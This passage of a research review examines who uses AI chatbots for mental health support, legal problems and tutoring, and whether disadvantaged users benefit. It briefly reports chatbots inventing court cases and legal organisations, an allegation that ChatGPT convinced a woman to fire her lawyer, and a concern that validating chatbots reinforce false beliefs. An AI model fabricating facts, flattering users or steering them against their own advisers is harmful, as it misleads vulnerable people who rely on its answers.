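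General AI use is harder to rule out. People who already use a chatbot at work may turn to it when they are unhappy because it is at hand. The Israeli study excluded people who never use AI, but its participants ranged from occasional to constant users. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) used an online survey covering all 50 states to study AI use for any purpose. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service, reports that the associations with depressive symptoms were mostly modest, although daily users aged 45 to 64 had 50% higher odds of at least moderate depression. So some people who use AI for emotional support may be frequent users who happen to be depressed. Depression may also lead people to use AI more, or AI use may lead to depression, and researchers cannot tell which from a survey taken at one time.

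There is also good evidence that distressed people seek more help from every source. About nine in ten teenagers involved in serious violence had looked for mental health support online, compared with 48% of those with no experience of violence. Dividing the chatbot figures by these shares shows that, among teenagers who looked for support online, about 42% of victims, 49% of perpetrators and 48% of those with no experience of violence used a chatbot. Within this group, teenagers with the most serious problems were no more likely than others to choose a chatbot. They used chatbots more overall because they were more likely to look for help online.

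Adults who have had professional help also use AI more. Ueda's figures imply that 43% of people currently seeing a mental health professional used AI for support each week, as did 39% of those who had seen one in the past and 24% of those who never had. After adjusting for symptoms and other characteristics, current patients had 2.14 times the odds of using AI compared with people who had never seen a professional, and former patients had 1.91 times the odds. Income made no clear difference. If lack of access were the main reason for use, we would expect people with professional help to use AI less and poorer people to use it more.

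This sample was unusual, though. Ueda recruited it from a commercial online panel, with invitations that described a survey about seeking help for mental health. Seventy per cent of the respondents had seen a mental health professional at some point, and 35% used AI for support every week, whereas only 16% of adults in the KFF poll had used it for mental health at all in the past year. Some of the respondents who had seen a professional may also have lost access since, because they lost their insurance or could no longer afford treatment.

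In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) found the same link among young people, using a nationally representative survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 conducted in November 2025. Those who had spoken with a physician about their mental health in the previous six months had 1.89 times the odds of having asked a chatbot for advice. Age was a stronger predictor, with 18- to 21-year-olds having 3.65 times the odds of 12- to 14-year-olds, but the physician comparison adjusted for age. It did not adjust for symptoms, so the link may simply reflect greater need among those who had spoken with a physician.

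The user population is also changing quickly. A survey that Brown University School of Public Health (2025) helped conduct found that about one in eight young people had used a chatbot for mental health advice. Later the same year, the survey by McBain and colleagues put the share at 19.2%. A description of these users can therefore become outdated within about a year.

### Does AI replace professional help?

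Distressed people make up a larger share of a chatbot's users than of the population, whether they use it because they have no professional to see or because they look for help wherever they can find it. But the reason affects how much they benefit on net, because a person with a therapist has a better human alternative than a person on a waiting list, and has someone who might notice bad advice.

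The therapist can do that only if the patient mentions the chatbot. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 63.3% of the young people who had used a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. Those who were seeing a physician may have been more open, but access to a professional does not guarantee that a patient will tell them about the advice.

Many users never take the problem to a professional. Only 42% of people who had used AI for mental health told KFF that they later followed up with a mental health professional, compared with 58% who followed up with a provider about physical health. The lower rate could reflect milder problems or the difficulty of getting treatment. In *AI use surging for mental health help among young people*, Powell (2026) interviewed Hao Yu of Harvard Medical School, who led a survey of 1,727 young Americans. Yu says that only half of those with mental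 health needs receive treatment, and that child psychiatrists are especially scarce. In England and Wales, the Youth Endowment Fund found that 53% of teenagers with a diagnosed mental health or neurodevelopmental condition were receiving no professional help. Among those who suspected a condition but had no diagnosis, the figure was 71%.

AI may also lead people to see professionals less. Among the 511 weekly AI users in Ueda's sample who had ever seen a professional, 28% had done so less often since starting to use AI for support, 14% more often, and the rest had noticed no change. Current patients were more likely to report an increase (26%) than a decrease (16%), while 35% of former patients reported a decrease. Grouping patients this way exaggerates the contrast, because anyone who stopped treatment after starting to use AI would be counted as a former patient. People also stop treatment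 because they recover or run out of money, and Ueda did not ask former patients why they had stopped.

In the same survey, people who had thought about killing themselves at least sometimes in the past year were about as likely as others to use AI for support each week, after adjustment for symptoms and other characteristics, but they had 2.42 times the odds of being heavy users. Heavy users included people who used AI for support every day or for an hour or more on several days a week. Only 99 respondents were heavy users, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the association remained under other definitions of heavy use.

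Heavy use matters because a chatbot can do harm in any conversation. Suppose that 18% of users have suicidal thoughts, the same share as in Ueda's whole sample, and that they each have three times as many conversations as other users. They would account for about 40% of all conversations. Researchers who asked only whether people used the chatbot would find no selection, even though a disproportionate share of conversations came from people at risk.

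There is good evidence that people in greater distress are more likely to use AI for mental health advice, and that age does not explain this. The evidence that they use it because they lack a professional is much weaker, resting mainly on a difference in use by insurance status in one poll and on the reasons people give. Ueda, however, found more use among people already in contact with professionals, as did McBain and colleagues. A better test of whether scarcity itself leads people to use AI would follow the same people before and after they lose insurance, or while they wait for treatment.

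## Who turns to AI with legal problems, and how do they fare?

People with legal problems, like people in distress, mostly use chatbots alongside other help. The most detailed evidence comes from the United Kingdom, where the legal charity JUSTICE and a research group, the Administrative Fairness Lab, surveyed 3,287 people in December 2025 and January 2026. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 1,428 of them had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, and that 233 of those (16.3%) had asked a chatbot for help, information or advice about it. Only 6% of the chatbot users (about 14 people, or 1% of everyone with a dispute) relied on a chatbot alone.

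The average chatbot user drew on 3.7 sources of help, such as relatives, search engines and government websites, compared with 1.9 for non-users. Even if the 3.7 includes the chatbot, its users consulted more other sources than non-users did. They were also somewhat more likely to have contacted a legal helpline or Citizens Advice, a charity that gives free advice. But 33.9% of chatbot users had consulted a solicitor, compared with 44.6% of non-users.

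These figures imply that about 19% of people who had not consulted a solicitor used a chatbot, compared with about 13% of those who had. The difference is too large to be due to chance, and it is what we would expect if people use chatbots because they can't get a solicitor. It could also reflect the kind of dispute. Consumer problems such as faulty goods and refunds were common in the conversations people shared, and few people would pay a solicitor to pursue a refund on a small purchase.

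Other differences have more to do with comfort with the technology. Among people with a dispute, 26% of those aged 18 to 24 had used a chatbot, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64, although legal problems were about equally common at all ages. Chatbot users were also more likely to be male and to have a job. Unemployed people are generally less able to pay a lawyer, so if need alone decided who used a chatbot, we would expect them to use one at least as often as people with jobs. Lacking a solicitor probably makes a chatbot more attractive, but mainly to people who already know how to use one.

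Seventy-seven of the users shared their conversations. Many asked about their rights or wanted a letter drafted. One person had been contacted by a bailiff about council tax on a former home and asked for a script to read out on the phone. Some already had a lawyer and used the chatbot to check the lawyer's work. Others said they were frightened or "lost and powerless" and wanted reassurance. JUSTICE suggests these users may get less reliable advice, because training a chatbot to be friendly and validating may make it more likely to reinforce false beliefs. If so, distress would make people keener to use the chatbot but less likely to get reliable advice from it. JUSTICE has not yet assessed the quality of the replies.

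Legal Futures' *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support* quotes JUSTICE's deputy legal director, Ellen Lefley, as saying that AI is meeting some unmet need "but not helping the most excluded or marginalised". The survey supports her point about excluded people better than her point about unmet need, because it shows that some groups use chatbots less but doesn't show that the people who use them end up better off.

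### People an online survey misses

JUSTICE recruited its respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Quotas matched the sample to the population by age, gender and ethnicity, but every respondent could use a website and fill in an online form. People who can't do those things are very unlikely to use a chatbot, even if they badly need a lawyer.

Surveys that leave out people who are offline can exaggerate selection by need. Suppose that 10% of people with a dispute are offline, and that none of them has a solicitor or uses a chatbot. Including them would lower the overall share using a chatbot only slightly, from 16.3% to 14.7%. But the share among people without a solicitor would fall from 19% to 16%, while the share among people with one would stay at 13%, which would halve the apparent effect of lacking a solicitor.

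Where researchers recruit people can affect how much experience those people have with AI. In autumn 2023, students at Stanford Law School (2024) interviewed 43 adults about using chatbots for legal problems, about half on Zoom through an online survey company and the rest in the lobby of a California family courthouse. The people recruited online were more likely to have used AI before than those at the courthouse. The difference may have narrowed, since chatbots are far more familiar now, but a developer who wants to know how people with a court case will use a chatbot would learn more from interviews at the courthouse.

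### More lawsuits without lawyers

Court records avoid this problem because they include everyone who files a case. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied civil cases in US federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. From 2005 to 2022, an average of 23,210 cases a year, about 11% of the total, involved someone without a lawyer. In the 2025 fiscal year, 41,490 did, or 16.8%. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports 29,323 for 2026 as of May.

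The rise in self-representation began after ChatGPT's release, and all but six states have since exceeded their previous highest count. It occurred mainly in cases where writing the complaint is much of the work, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and hardly at all in fields such as patents. Zhang and colleagues used prisoners' petitions as a comparison group because prisoners have little access to chatbots. Across 89 federal districts, self-representation among everyone else rose 6.6 percentage points more than among prisoners, or 5.7 points more after adjusting for an earlier upward trend.

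This evidence doesn't prove that AI caused the rise, as Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts argues in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. He suggests that consumer debt and defaults could also have driven people into court, and notes that filings by people without lawyers rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession. The recent increase is much larger, at 79% above the earlier average, so economic trouble is unlikely to explain most of it.

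Shah and Levy also looked for AI-generated text directly by running 200 complaints from each year through a commercial detector, which flagged 1.0% of those from 2023 and 18.0% of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark they relied on did not test the detector on legal text, and that such detectors wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers more often. The detector flagged only one of 800 complaints filed before 2023, which largely answers the first objection. The second is harder to dismiss because Shah and Levy's sample contained too few complaints by people without lawyers, so it may have included few lay people writing in a second language.

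AI use may be higher in state courts, which handle nearly all American cases. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* describes a Stanford study of two California counties. More than a third of the civil lawsuits filed there in 2026, excluding debt collection cases, showed signs of AI-assisted writing.

### Who the new litigants are

The growth in self-represented federal cases came from people who chose to sue. The number of cases with a self-represented plaintiff rose from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167, while the number with a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Defendants are arguably in greater need, because they can't avoid the dispute by staying out of court. But federal records leave out most tenants facing eviction and people sued over a debt, because their cases are mostly in state courts.

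The new litigants were not especially poor either. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) examined about 2.8 million federal filings and the text of 12,842 complaints by people without lawyers. A plaintiff who cannot afford the court fee can ask to file without paying it in advance. The share of self-represented plaintiffs who did so fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT's release to 35.9% afterwards, while filings by self-represented plaintiffs rose by 55%. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the growth came from people who paid the fee. But the fee is only $405, and many people who can pay it could not pay a lawyer thousands of dollars.

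Cohen-Sasson then flagged complaints that read as if AI had written them, based on how even their sentence lengths were, how varied their vocabulary was and how often they used words typical of AI text. Among complaints not written on a court's standard form, the share flagged rose by 13.9 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. Fee waivers were about as common among the flagged complaints (27.3%) as among the others (24.4%). The flagged complaints came more often from people who had not appeared in the data before (79.4% compared with 70.2%), so habitual litigants do not explain them.

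### How their cases end

The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.4 in the others, but they did worse. Among closed cases, courts dismissed 61.1% of those with a flagged complaint and 53.6% of the rest. Flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant answered. Among cases that ended in a clear judgment for one side, plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged cases and 8.4% of the others, but that difference means little because only 47 flagged cases ended this way.

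People with weak claims might never have sued without a chatbot to write the complaint, so AI may have changed who filed rather than how well they argued. The flagged group probably also leaves out the more skilful users, because AI use is harder to detect when someone rewrites the chatbot's work in their own words than when they paste in the first draft. The dismissal rate of flagged complaints may therefore overstate how badly AI users do.

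Shah and Levy found little change in outcomes among all self-represented cases. Of the cases that ended within 180 days of filing, about 63% were dismissed, compared with 60% before ChatGPT, and 23% settled, compared with 20%. This is compatible with Cohen-Sasson's result, because if about one complaint in seven is flagged, a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher among those complaints would raise the overall rate by only about one point.

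Although the percentages were stable, the number of settlements grew from about 390 a quarter to more than 900 as filings rose. This probably helped plaintiffs who would otherwise have dropped their claims, but those who would otherwise have hired a lawyer may have settled for less. The number of cases brought with a lawyer hardly changed, which suggests that most of the new plaintiffs would not otherwise have gone to court, although new clients could have replaced any who decided to go without a lawyer.

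According to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, an insurer has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability claim she had already settled.

### Fabricated citations

Chatbots sometimes invent court cases, and people then cite them to a judge. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, collects court decisions that deal with such inventions. He had 2,334 in November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Of the 1,058 he had from the United States by June, about 60% involved people without lawyers and 40% involved lawyers, according to *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026). In the United Kingdom, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) attributes 64% of 100 confirmed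 or suspected incidents to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers.

The counts of detected errors do not show whether people without lawyers make this mistake more often, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepared with AI. If people without lawyers submitted 17% of all AI-assisted filings in the United States, the 60–40 split would mean that courts caught a fabrication about seven times as often in their AI-assisted filings as in lawyers'. If they submitted 75%, courts would have caught one half as often in their filings. Lee warns that the UK figures do not establish comparative rates either.

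Errors also enter these collections only if someone notices them and a judge mentions them. A tenant without a lawyer may not know how to look up the cases an opponent cites, as a law firm probably would. Invented cases are also unusually easy to expose. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, points out that AI's mistakes also include arguments that quietly hurt the client, such as a poor choice of defence, and nobody counts those.

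Fabrications may be getting rarer. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he attributes the decline largely to better models. Since AI-assisted filings were becoming more common over roughly the same period, the rate per filing has probably fallen faster than the count. But the figures for recent months could still rise as he finds more decisions, and judges may mention the problem less often now that it is familiar.

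### How good are the answers?

A legal chatbot meant for the public should not be tested with lawyers. Lou and Shin (2026) argue in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that the standard tests of legal AI use questions an expert has already prepared, with the relevant facts in a sensible order and everything else removed. People without lawyers tend to leave out important facts or bury them in a long story. In an earlier experiment that Lou and Shin describe, lay people and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts. Retired judges, who did not know who had written which, rated the lay versions lower overall.

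To see whether this affects AI, Lou and Shin took 100 multiple-choice questions from a law exam benchmark, added typing errors to some versions and surrounded others with irrelevant descriptions of scenery. Accuracy generally fell in all three models. The models were small and are now old, and even the mildest version with typing errors had one in every fourth word, which is worse than most people's typing. On the other hand, scenery is easier to separate from the facts that matter than a tenant's account of a quarrel with the landlord. Lou and Shin did not test what happens when a crucial fact is missing.

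The Stanford students asked their interviewees to imagine coming home to an eviction notice, and watched what they typed into a chatbot. Beginners asked the vaguest questions. One typed only "renters rights", while someone with more experience asked about eviction in Florida. Naming the state matters because the rules differ between states. The students saw chatbots invent legal organisations and cases, and give incomplete lists of rights without saying they were incomplete. Yet average trust in the chatbot, on a scale from 0 to 6, rose from 2.3 to 3.4 after people used it. Beginners rated the experience almost as helpful as experts did (4.3 compared with 4.7 out of 6), so they may not have noticed when their answers were worse.

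The students did not grade the answers, so beginners' vague questions are only indirect evidence that the chatbots served beginners worse. The chatbots date from 2023, and current models may handle vague questions better. Neither project covered debt or family law, although people had asked about both in the conversations they shared with JUSTICE.

Current models have trouble with complicated legal work. Zhang and colleagues cite an October 2026 evaluation by the testing company Vals AI, in which the best model fully completed only about a quarter of the demanding professional legal tasks it was given. Partly correct answers did not count, and the tasks were meant for professionals, so the result is weak evidence of how well models answer a question about a tenancy deposit. But it suggests that people with complicated disputes would get worse help than people with simple ones.

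Staff at a legal aid office, which gives free help to people who can't afford a lawyer, are better able than their clients to choose which facts to give a chatbot and to check its reply. Suppose a chatbot gets 20% of answers wrong, and an adviser spots three-quarters of the errors while a tenant spots one-quarter. The adviser would then act on a wrong answer 5% of the time and the tenant 15%. A trial among staff could therefore make the risk of acting on a wrong answer look a third as high as it would be for the public.

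Research has concentrated on professionals' use of AI. Holli Sargeant of Cambridge University reviewed AI in administrative, civil and family justice for the Nuffield Foundation. According to Legal Futures, she found plenty of evidence about efficiency and task performance, but very little about whether AI helps people obtain justice. Professionals don't always protect people from AI's errors, because they don't always check its output. By October 2025, Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, had identified 114 American cases in which lawyers or their staff had filed material that AI had made up.

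### Connecting the user to the outcome

Whether AI attracts the people with the greatest legal need depends on how we measure need. People who have not seen a solicitor use chatbots more, but so do people who are young and employed, and most of the new plaintiffs in federal court could pay the fee. The evidence that chatbots serve people without lawyers worse is weaker. Their questions are probably harder to answer well, and the complaints that AI seems to have written for them fail more often, but either could be true even if chatbots don't give them worse advice.

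The research lacks a study that follows the same people from their circumstances, through the answers they received, to the result of their dispute. Developers face little outside pressure to produce one. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulation of legal services in England and Wales, reports in *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* that almost no standards have been written for consumer AI legal tools. Protection is weakest in identifying vulnerable people, directing them to specialist help and giving them a way to complain.

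JUSTICE already has some of what such a study would need. It holds survey answers and real conversations, and it plans follow-up interviews. Lawyers could grade the chatbots' replies and compare the grades for users who had a solicitor and those who did not. But if the 77 people who shared conversations resemble the other chatbot users, only about 26 of them had consulted a solicitor. With groups that small, even a difference between error rates of 20% and 40% might not be distinguishable from chance.

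## Which students use AI tutors, and which benefit?

Schools know how well each student was doing before a tutoring program began, and they test the same students afterwards. Research on legal chatbots lacks this kind of record. Researchers have used school records to study who uses a tutor and who learns from it. Students who are behind often use a tutor least, even when it is free.

### Optional tutoring

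Some of the clearest figures come from a service with human tutors. In spring 2021, Aspire Public Schools, a network of 36 charter schools in California, let its 7,000 middle and high school students text a tutor at any hour, free of charge. Robinson, Bisht and Loeb (2025) report in *The inequity of opt-in educational resources* that only 19% of students used the service without further encouragement. Among students who had failed a class with a D or an F the previous autumn, 12% did, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news organisation. Students who were doing well were twice as likely to use it as those who had failed a class. If all students who had not failed a class used it at that higher rate, those who had failed one made up about 42% of all students but only 26% of users.

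Robinson and colleagues tried to increase the use of tutoring in a randomised trial with 4,763 students. Messages to students alone had no effect, but messages to both students and parents raised the share of students who used tutoring by 46%, to about 27%. Of the students in that group, 59% passed all their courses, compared with 55% of those who got no messages. Tutoring is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The messages brought in about 8 extra users per 100 students, so half of them would have had to go from failing a course to passing everything, and most users had no more than four sessions all term. The repeated messages may also have led parents to pay more attention to school, which could have improved results.

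People in greater mental distress look for more help from every source because they want relief, but a student who is behind in mathematics may not want to do more mathematics. Oreopoulos and Low point out that the effort of asking for help is immediate, while the benefit of understanding one more problem is distant and uncertain. Asking also takes some skill. They report that Khan Academy's leaders have acknowledged that students often struggle to come up with questions to ask a conversational tutor.

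### AI tutors in lesson time

Setting aside time at school removes some of these obstacles, but many students still don't use the tutor. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials with a total of 355 elementary school children, most of them from poor families. The children were supposed to spend at least two half-hour sessions a week with an AI reading tutor. Some worked alone, and others had a human helper who encouraged them but did not teach reading.

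Among the children working alone, 39% in one school district and 47% in the other never used the program. Including these children, average use was about 2 minutes a week in the first district and 5 in the second. The provider says students typically start to benefit at 30 minutes a week. The children who used the program were higher achieving and less likely to receive special education. Staff may have excused some children with special needs, although the plan was for everyone to take part.

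The helpers increased use by about 1 minute a week in the first district and 4 in the second. They did not detectably increase the share of children who ever used the program, so they probably got existing users to do more and brought in few new ones. Reading scores did not improve.

Students had less choice in the Khanmigo trial in Tennessee. The participants were below grade level and already had to attend remedial mathematics sessions, scheduled daily for 25 to 40 minutes in small groups. While practising, they could open Khanmigo with one click, and it would give hints and ask questions but not supply answers. Oreopoulos and Low assigned some grades to the program, and the others continued with their usual mix of teaching, worksheets and other software.

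Students assigned to the program practised for about 30 minutes a week. Their scores rose by roughly 0.06 standard deviations per school year over the two years, and by 0.08 in the second year alone. But most rarely asked the tutor for help. In the second year, the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of students' messages, 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, 39.4% were bare answers to the tutor's questions, and 12.6% were replies such as "idk" or requests for the answer. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open by default, but this had no detectable effect on how often students used it.

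The AI therefore probably contributed little to the improvement in scores. Scores rose about as much as earlier research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor would predict for the same amount of practice. Among students who mastered the same number of skills, those who chatted more with Khanmigo did not improve more. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the study had highlighted "how much motivation matters". Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo so that it starts automatically during practice.

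Compulsory sessions can determine who practises, but students still decide whether to ask for help. Oreopoulos and Low found that the program's effect differed only slightly between students with higher and lower earlier scores, and the differences were not statistically significant. But their estimates rule out only large differences, and all the students in the trial started out behind, so it cannot show what stronger students would have gained.

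### Do stronger students gain more?

If stronger students use a tutor more, selection is advantageous only if they also gain more from it. Suppose that, for the students in the Aspire figures, using the service would raise test scores by 3 points for those who had failed a class and by 2 points for the rest. The average gain would be 2.4 points if everyone used it, but 2.3 among actual users. Selection on net benefit would be slightly adverse because the students with more to gain were less likely to use the service. If the two gains were swapped, selection would be advantageous.

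The largest study of this question found that stronger students gain more. Eames, Brunskill and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-assisted learning in the real world*, analysed three years of records from more than 200,000 American students whose districts used Khan Academy. Motivated students practise more and also do better in tests, so comparing heavy and light users would have exaggerated the benefit. Yamkovenko, one of the researchers, explains in *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms* that they dealt with this by measuring each student's exposure as the average practice time of their classmates, then checking whether scores rose when the same teacher's classes practised more.

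A class that practised for 6.6 hours a year scored 0.031 standard deviations higher than it would have with no practice. Higher-achieving students benefited most, partly because they practised for longer and got through more skills. According to Oreopoulos and Low, weaker students also appear to gain less from each hour. But Emma Brunskill, another of the researchers, says in Stanford University's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills* (2026) that the benefits were more equal when the team measured practice by skills mastered instead of time. A weaker student who masters a skill may therefore benefit about as much as a stronger one, but take longer to master it. The data are from 2021 to 2023, so they mainly cover practice exercises, not conversations with an AI tutor.

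Other research suggests that weaker students can gain as much as others, or more, once they are using a tutor. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (2025) is a meta-analysis of American studies of software that adapts lessons and hints to each student. The average benefit was 0.27 standard deviations in studies aimed at low achievers and 0.22 in studies of students in general. *A Causal Framework for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects of On-Demand Tutoring* (2026) found that the estimated benefit of individual tutoring sessions was larger for students with a weaker grasp of the material. The benefit was 1.87 percentage points larger for each standard deviation decrease in a student's predicted mastery.

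Weaker students may need supervision to benefit. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) reports a trial in India in which supervised sessions at school increased Khan Academy use from 7 to 47 minutes a week. Mathematics scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks, and students at all levels of achievement improved. Weaker students may also need more time. *Who Benefits, and When?* (2026), a study of AI-supported mathematics lessons, found that lower-performing students improved later than others, so a shorter study could have missed much of their progress.

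### Compulsory and optional help with physics

The choice to use AI may itself affect who benefits. Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* with two five-week experiments at a high school in southwest China. The school banned smart devices in classrooms, so students wrote their physics mistakes on paper, staff scanned the sheets, and students later received printed feedback.

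In the first experiment, with 121 students, teachers required everyone to report homework mistakes. One group got the same problems back two and seven days later with AI-written hints and the workbook's answers, and another got the problems with only the workbook's answers. In the second experiment, with 266 students, one group could decide whether to ask for AI help and what kind, such as a hint, an explanation or more practice problems. Each experiment had a control group that received no feedback. The table gives the effects on exam scores in standard deviations.

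| Earlier physics score | Compulsory review, AI hints and workbook answers | Compulsory review, workbook answers only | Optional AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top third | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.38 |
| Middle third | 0.10 | −0.54 | −0.03 |
| Bottom third | 0.67 | 0.74 | −0.20 |

Only the gains of 0.67 and 0.38 and the loss of 0.54 were statistically significant. Compulsory review with AI hints helped the bottom third, while optional AI help benefited only the top third.

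The hints may not have caused the first result. The bottom third improved about as much with workbook answers alone, although that estimate narrowly missed statistical significance, so going back over their mistakes may have helped them instead. The groups were also tiny, with 13 students from the bottom third receiving AI hints and 10 in the control group. The difference between the top and bottom thirds under compulsory AI review (0.57 standard deviations) could easily be due to chance.

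Among students with optional help, the difference between the top and bottom thirds was about the same size, but the groups were larger, so chance is a less likely explanation. Still, Dai and colleagues tested many combinations of groups and outcomes, which makes some striking results likely by chance alone. A third version, in which students reported a difficulty and the system chose the feedback, had no significant effect on any group's scores.

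Use alone does not explain who benefited from optional help. Across the two versions of the on-demand system, students in the middle third made the most requests (9.0 on average, compared with 6.3 in the top third and 4.4 in the bottom third), but their scores did not improve. Students with full control over their feedback got useful responses only if they said clearly what they needed, which stronger students were probably better at doing.

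### Chatbots that give answers

Khanmigo makes students work for an answer, while an ordinary chatbot will usually just supply one. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this difference in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), an experiment with around 1,000 high school students in Turkey. According to Oreopoulos and Low, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. Students who used a second version of the tool, which gave guidance instead of solutions, avoided this harm.

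The alternative to an AI tutor is often doing the homework unaided, which takes longer but teaches the student more. Unlike a patient who gets bad medical advice, a student may get the correct answer they asked for and still do worse in the exam, so error rates don't measure this harm.

An ordinary chatbot does not always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly chose some students who could use AI, mainly ChatGPT. On tests without AI, these students scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the others immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, although the later result was less certain.

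How students used the AI seemed to matter. Of those who used it, 61% worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, 9% had it do the work for them, and most of the rest did both. The students who had AI do the work submitted much better essays than the control group, by 1.5 standard deviations, but this advantage was gone when they wrote another essay without AI a week later. However, that 9% is only about six students, and they may already have been less interested in the topic.

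Experiments that steer students towards one kind of use avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes reviewed six of them, including Bastani's, in which researchers encouraged or required some students to use an AI tool as a tutor. This raised later test scores in four of the six, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not improve their exam results.

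Teachers can also build tools that demand effort. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) had instructors design AI tools for their own courses. Most of the tools required students to attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before seeing an answer. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations. But about half of the instructors said use was uneven or depended on the context, and one recalled that "some people used it a lot, while the rest used it once". The average gain could therefore hide large differences between students.

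### Do weaker students rely more on AI for answers?

There is good theoretical reason to expect weaker students to ask for answers more often. In Contractor and Reyes's model, a student hands an essay over to AI if the AI's version is good enough compared with what the student would have written. Students who value learning the material less do this more readily. Handing the essay over improves it more for a weak writer, so if two students care equally about learning, the weaker writer is more tempted.

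Their experiment did not find this pattern, at least in who used AI at all. Students with lower grades were about as likely to use it as students with higher grades, and the best predictor was how often they already used AI for their studies. But the college was selective and the average grade was close to an A-minus, so few participants can have been struggling. The students also had little reason to save time, because they had to stay for the whole session and could win money for doing well in the tests. Students doing homework in their own time have much more to gain by finishing early.

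The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds that covers a much wider range of students. In *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, the OECD reports lower science scores among students who give AI particular pieces of their schoolwork, for example to summarise a text, write a draft or look things up, than among students who do not. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter on the same results, reports this pattern in most countries. But students who use AI every week for general help with learning score, on average, about as well as those who never use it for this.

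We would expect these differences if weaker students use AI to get work done, while students of all abilities use it to learn. Poverty does not seem to explain them. Poorer students tend to score lower, but they also have less access to AI, according to *PISA in Spain*, an article in the Catalan newspaper *Ara*. Poverty should therefore make AI users look stronger than non-users, not weaker.

But the results could equally mean that AI makes students worse at science, because PISA tested them only once and cannot show how they were doing before they began using AI. Students who avoid AI may also be unusual in other ways, since only 14% of students said they never or almost never used it for schoolwork (The Star, *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns*, 2026).

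Studies of how individual students use chatbots have the same problem. Contractor and Reyes cite Liu and colleagues (2026), who found that people who asked an AI for hints later did 0.29 standard deviations better on unaided problems than people who asked it for answers. Asking for answers may have stopped people from learning, or weaker people may have been more likely to ask for answers. The second explanation would be evidence of adverse selection, but to tell which is right, we would need to know how well people did before using the AI.

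### Tools that demand effort and tools that remove it

A tutor that withholds answers makes more work for students, especially those who struggle to say what they don't understand. A chatbot that gives answers saves work, most of all for students who find the homework hardest. A struggling student might therefore ignore Khanmigo in class and rely on ChatGPT at home. Selection could then be advantageous for the tutor and adverse for the chatbot, even if both ran on the same AI model.

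The evidence that effort keeps weaker students away from tutors is fairly strong. It comes from human and AI tutoring, in different subjects and age groups, and the differences in use at Aspire were large. But the schools were American, most had many poor students, and researchers have not shown that effort was the reason. It is less certain that this selection is advantageous. Eames and colleagues found larger gains among stronger students, and the physics experiment suggests the same for optional help, but several other studies found that weaker students gain at least as much when they do use a tutor. If those studies are right, the students who stay away are missing help that would have worked for them.

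For answer-giving chatbots, the evidence on how they affect learning is stronger than the evidence on who uses them. Experiments show that these chatbots can harm learning, and that steering students towards tutoring often improves their later results. But adverse selection also requires weaker students to rely on the chatbots more, and the main evidence for that is the PISA correlation, which has other plausible explanations.

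## Do AI systems give worse help to disadvantaged users?

Adverse selection also requires that a chatbot serve its most likely users worse than other people. People with little schooling, limited English, a low income or no access to a professional could get worse help in three ways. The chatbot might give them worse answers because of who they appear to be. They might leave out important facts, or fail to act on a good answer. Or they might get the same answer as everyone else but be harmed more by following it.

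Each problem needs a different remedy. Retraining could stop a model from treating users differently, but its advice still wouldn't account for a symptom the user hadn't mentioned, and the user might still be unable to afford what it recommended.

### Answers that depend on who is asking

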